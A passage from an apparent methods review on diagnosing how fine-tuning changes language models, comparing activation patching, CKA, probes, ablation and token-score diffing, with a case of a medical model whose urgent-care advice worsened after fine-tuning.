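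The patched placebo is also a weaker control than it seems. Ciaperoni and colleagues treat the lack of a significant rise as a sign that the patch specifically reverses the harmful change. But patching in base activations should pull any fine-tuned model towards the base model. The placebo's rate started above the base model's 29.0% and fell to 28.0%. This fall may be chance, since the interval runs from a drop of 20.4 points to a rise of 2.2, but we would expect it if the patch undoes any fine-tuning.

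Ciaperoni and colleagues trained the probe on layer-22 activations to tell the base model's responses from the fine-tuned model's, which it did with over 90% accuracy. Subtracting a multiple of the probe's direction from the activations moved the fine-tuned model's responses towards safer advice without altering any weights. The probe provided a way to control the change, but the medical labels came from the sparse autoencoder, which linked the change to features for acute symptoms. A probe for symptom urgency, applied to both checkpoints, could have tested whether the fine-tuned model still distinguished emergencies from minor complaints.

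The size of the recovery is uncertain because the two scoring methods disagree. By keyword scoring, the patch restored about two-thirds of the lost recommendations. When GPT-5.3 rated the safety of responses from 1 to 5, the base model scored 3.57, the fine-tuned model 1.97 and the patched model 3.73, which would be a full recovery. Keyword scoring can miss a recommendation phrased in unusual words, and GPT-5.3 may give high ratings to responses that sound cautious but don't recommend going to hospital. Having doctors rate a larger set of responses would give a better estimate.

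The method was also harder to apply to larger models. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, linear CKA was lowest at the last layer, where patching reproduces the base model's output. Because a few units with very large activations dominated the score, Ciaperoni and colleagues used whitened CKA, which first gives every unit the same variance. It pointed to layer 13 of 32 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen3-4B, but patching at layer 15 produced some broken text, so they used layer 13 in Qwen3-4B too. In Qwen2.5-14B it still pointed to the last layer, so they chose the third from the end.

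Patching moved the responses towards the base model's in all three cases. Patches at many depths might have done the same, so this is weak evidence that CKA had found the best layer.

### An order of work

It makes sense to start with behaviour, because a researcher can't explain a shift before establishing that it exceeds the noise. Comparing representational geometry comes next, since it covers the whole network with little work. It should produce a shortlist of layers and inputs rather than a single candidate. Probes at those layers can then test guesses about what changed, such as whether the model still distinguishes urgent symptoms from minor ones.

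Restoring base activations tests whether the candidates matter. The researcher should patch activations both ways between the base and changed models at several depths, then restore only the part along the probe's direction. If this smaller patch brings back most of the old behaviour, and patching a random direction of similar variance doesn't, that is good evidence that the named property is involved. A developer who also wants to know whether training could have avoided the change has to retrain with the relevant layers frozen.

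Ciaperoni and colleagues outline a different order, starting with probes on checkpoints saved during training, to find when and where a property becomes readable, and then moving to patching. This order is better when someone already suspects a particular property and has the checkpoints. No checkpoints had been analysed for the medical model, so it is unknown when in training its advice deteriorated.

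Using geometry to shortlist layers fails when the decisive change is geometrically small, because the shortlist will contain the wrong layers. Across 29 combinations of models and behaviours, Sharma and Trivedi found that neither the size of the activation difference nor the depth at which weights had changed was a good predictor of the depth at which patching reversed a behaviour, with correlations no stronger than 0.35.

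In that case the researcher can skip the geometric comparison and search by patching. They patch halfway up the network first, then lower if the old behaviour returns or higher if it doesn't, and repeat. For 40 layers, this takes about six patches in each direction.

The search assumes that a hybrid of two checkpoints behaves somewhere between the two, which isn't always true. Laubrock joined the first eight layers of a fine-tuned Apertus model to the upper layers of its base model. At telling human from AI texts, the base model scored 0.43, the fine-tuned model −0.04 and the hybrid −0.50. Patching a few neighbouring layers can reveal such cases.

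It also helps to test the hybrids on a task that training did not affect. Laubrock used factual statements, and the hybrids scored about the same as the original models. But the models were good at that task, so a small disturbance was less likely to show than on a task where they were close to guessing. Another useful control is to add random noise as large as the difference between the checkpoints. Sharma and Trivedi found that such noise left the fine-tuned behaviour in place, so the size of the disturbance could not explain the effect of their patches.

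Researchers may not know which behaviour to measure. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that two checkpoints give to possible next tokens and collects the tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more. These tokens can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even when the text is about something else, and the method doesn't need access to activations. In tests on models with deliberately inserted biases, it identified more than a third of the biases without targeted questions. It can suggest behaviours to test, but finding no problems with it would not be enough to approve an update.

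### Geometry moved but behaviour did not

If the geometric change exceeds the noise floor, the first thing to check is whether the behavioural test was too narrow. The similarity table shows which inputs moved most relative to the others, and these are the ones to test next.

If behaviour stays the same there too, restoring the base activations can show whether the model now relies on the change. In the toy network, undoing change A, which shrank the unused coordinate, does no harm, but undoing a quarter turn does harm if the readout has adjusted to it. This reliance matters to a developer who plans to combine layers from different checkpoints.

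### A probe fell but ablation shows no effect

The researcher may have run the ablation on the wrong checkpoint. Ablating v in the toy network has no effect once change B has deleted it. To test whether losing a property could have harmed a model, the researcher has to ablate it in the base checkpoint, where it is still readable.

If that ablation also has no effect, the model probably never used the property at that layer. Before accepting this, the researcher should train a new probe after the ablation, as Jiang recommends, to check that the property is gone. They should also look for later components that might have compensated for the ablation.

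Removing the property may instead harm the base model even though the changed model behaves normally. In that case, the changed model probably does the task another way, or now encodes the property in a form that the probe can't detect. A nonlinear probe, or probes at other layers and tokens, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Behaviour moved but geometry did not

The comparison may have covered the wrong tokens. In the three model families for which Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage of post-training, CKA on the text tokens was between 0.97 and 0.999, even though the models' answers about those texts had changed. At the token where the answer forms, the median CKA was only between 0.65 and 0.85. The scores near 1 on the text tokens are also weak evidence of stability, because uncorrected linear CKA tends to be too high with so few inputs (238 texts for about 4,000 units).

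If the geometry is stable at every token, the change may lie in a low-variance direction or in the readout. Patching can distinguish these cases. Restoring the toy network's old hidden state repairs change B but not change C, which affected only the readout. So when a patch at layer 10 of a deep network fails, the researcher should try later layers.

A patch can also fail because it is too small. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes patches between a fine-tuned model and a later version of it, used to test whether further training had changed how the model represents the carry in arithmetic. The patches covered one to eight tokens. In a test on 15 pairs of problems, their effect at one layer differed between the two checkpoints by only −0.022 in log probability, with an interval of −0.267 to 0.173, which is still consistent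 with a change of about 20% in the odds of an answer. The mechanism may also involve more tokens or layers than the patches covered. Patching every token at once would test this, although we would learn less from a success about where the change is.
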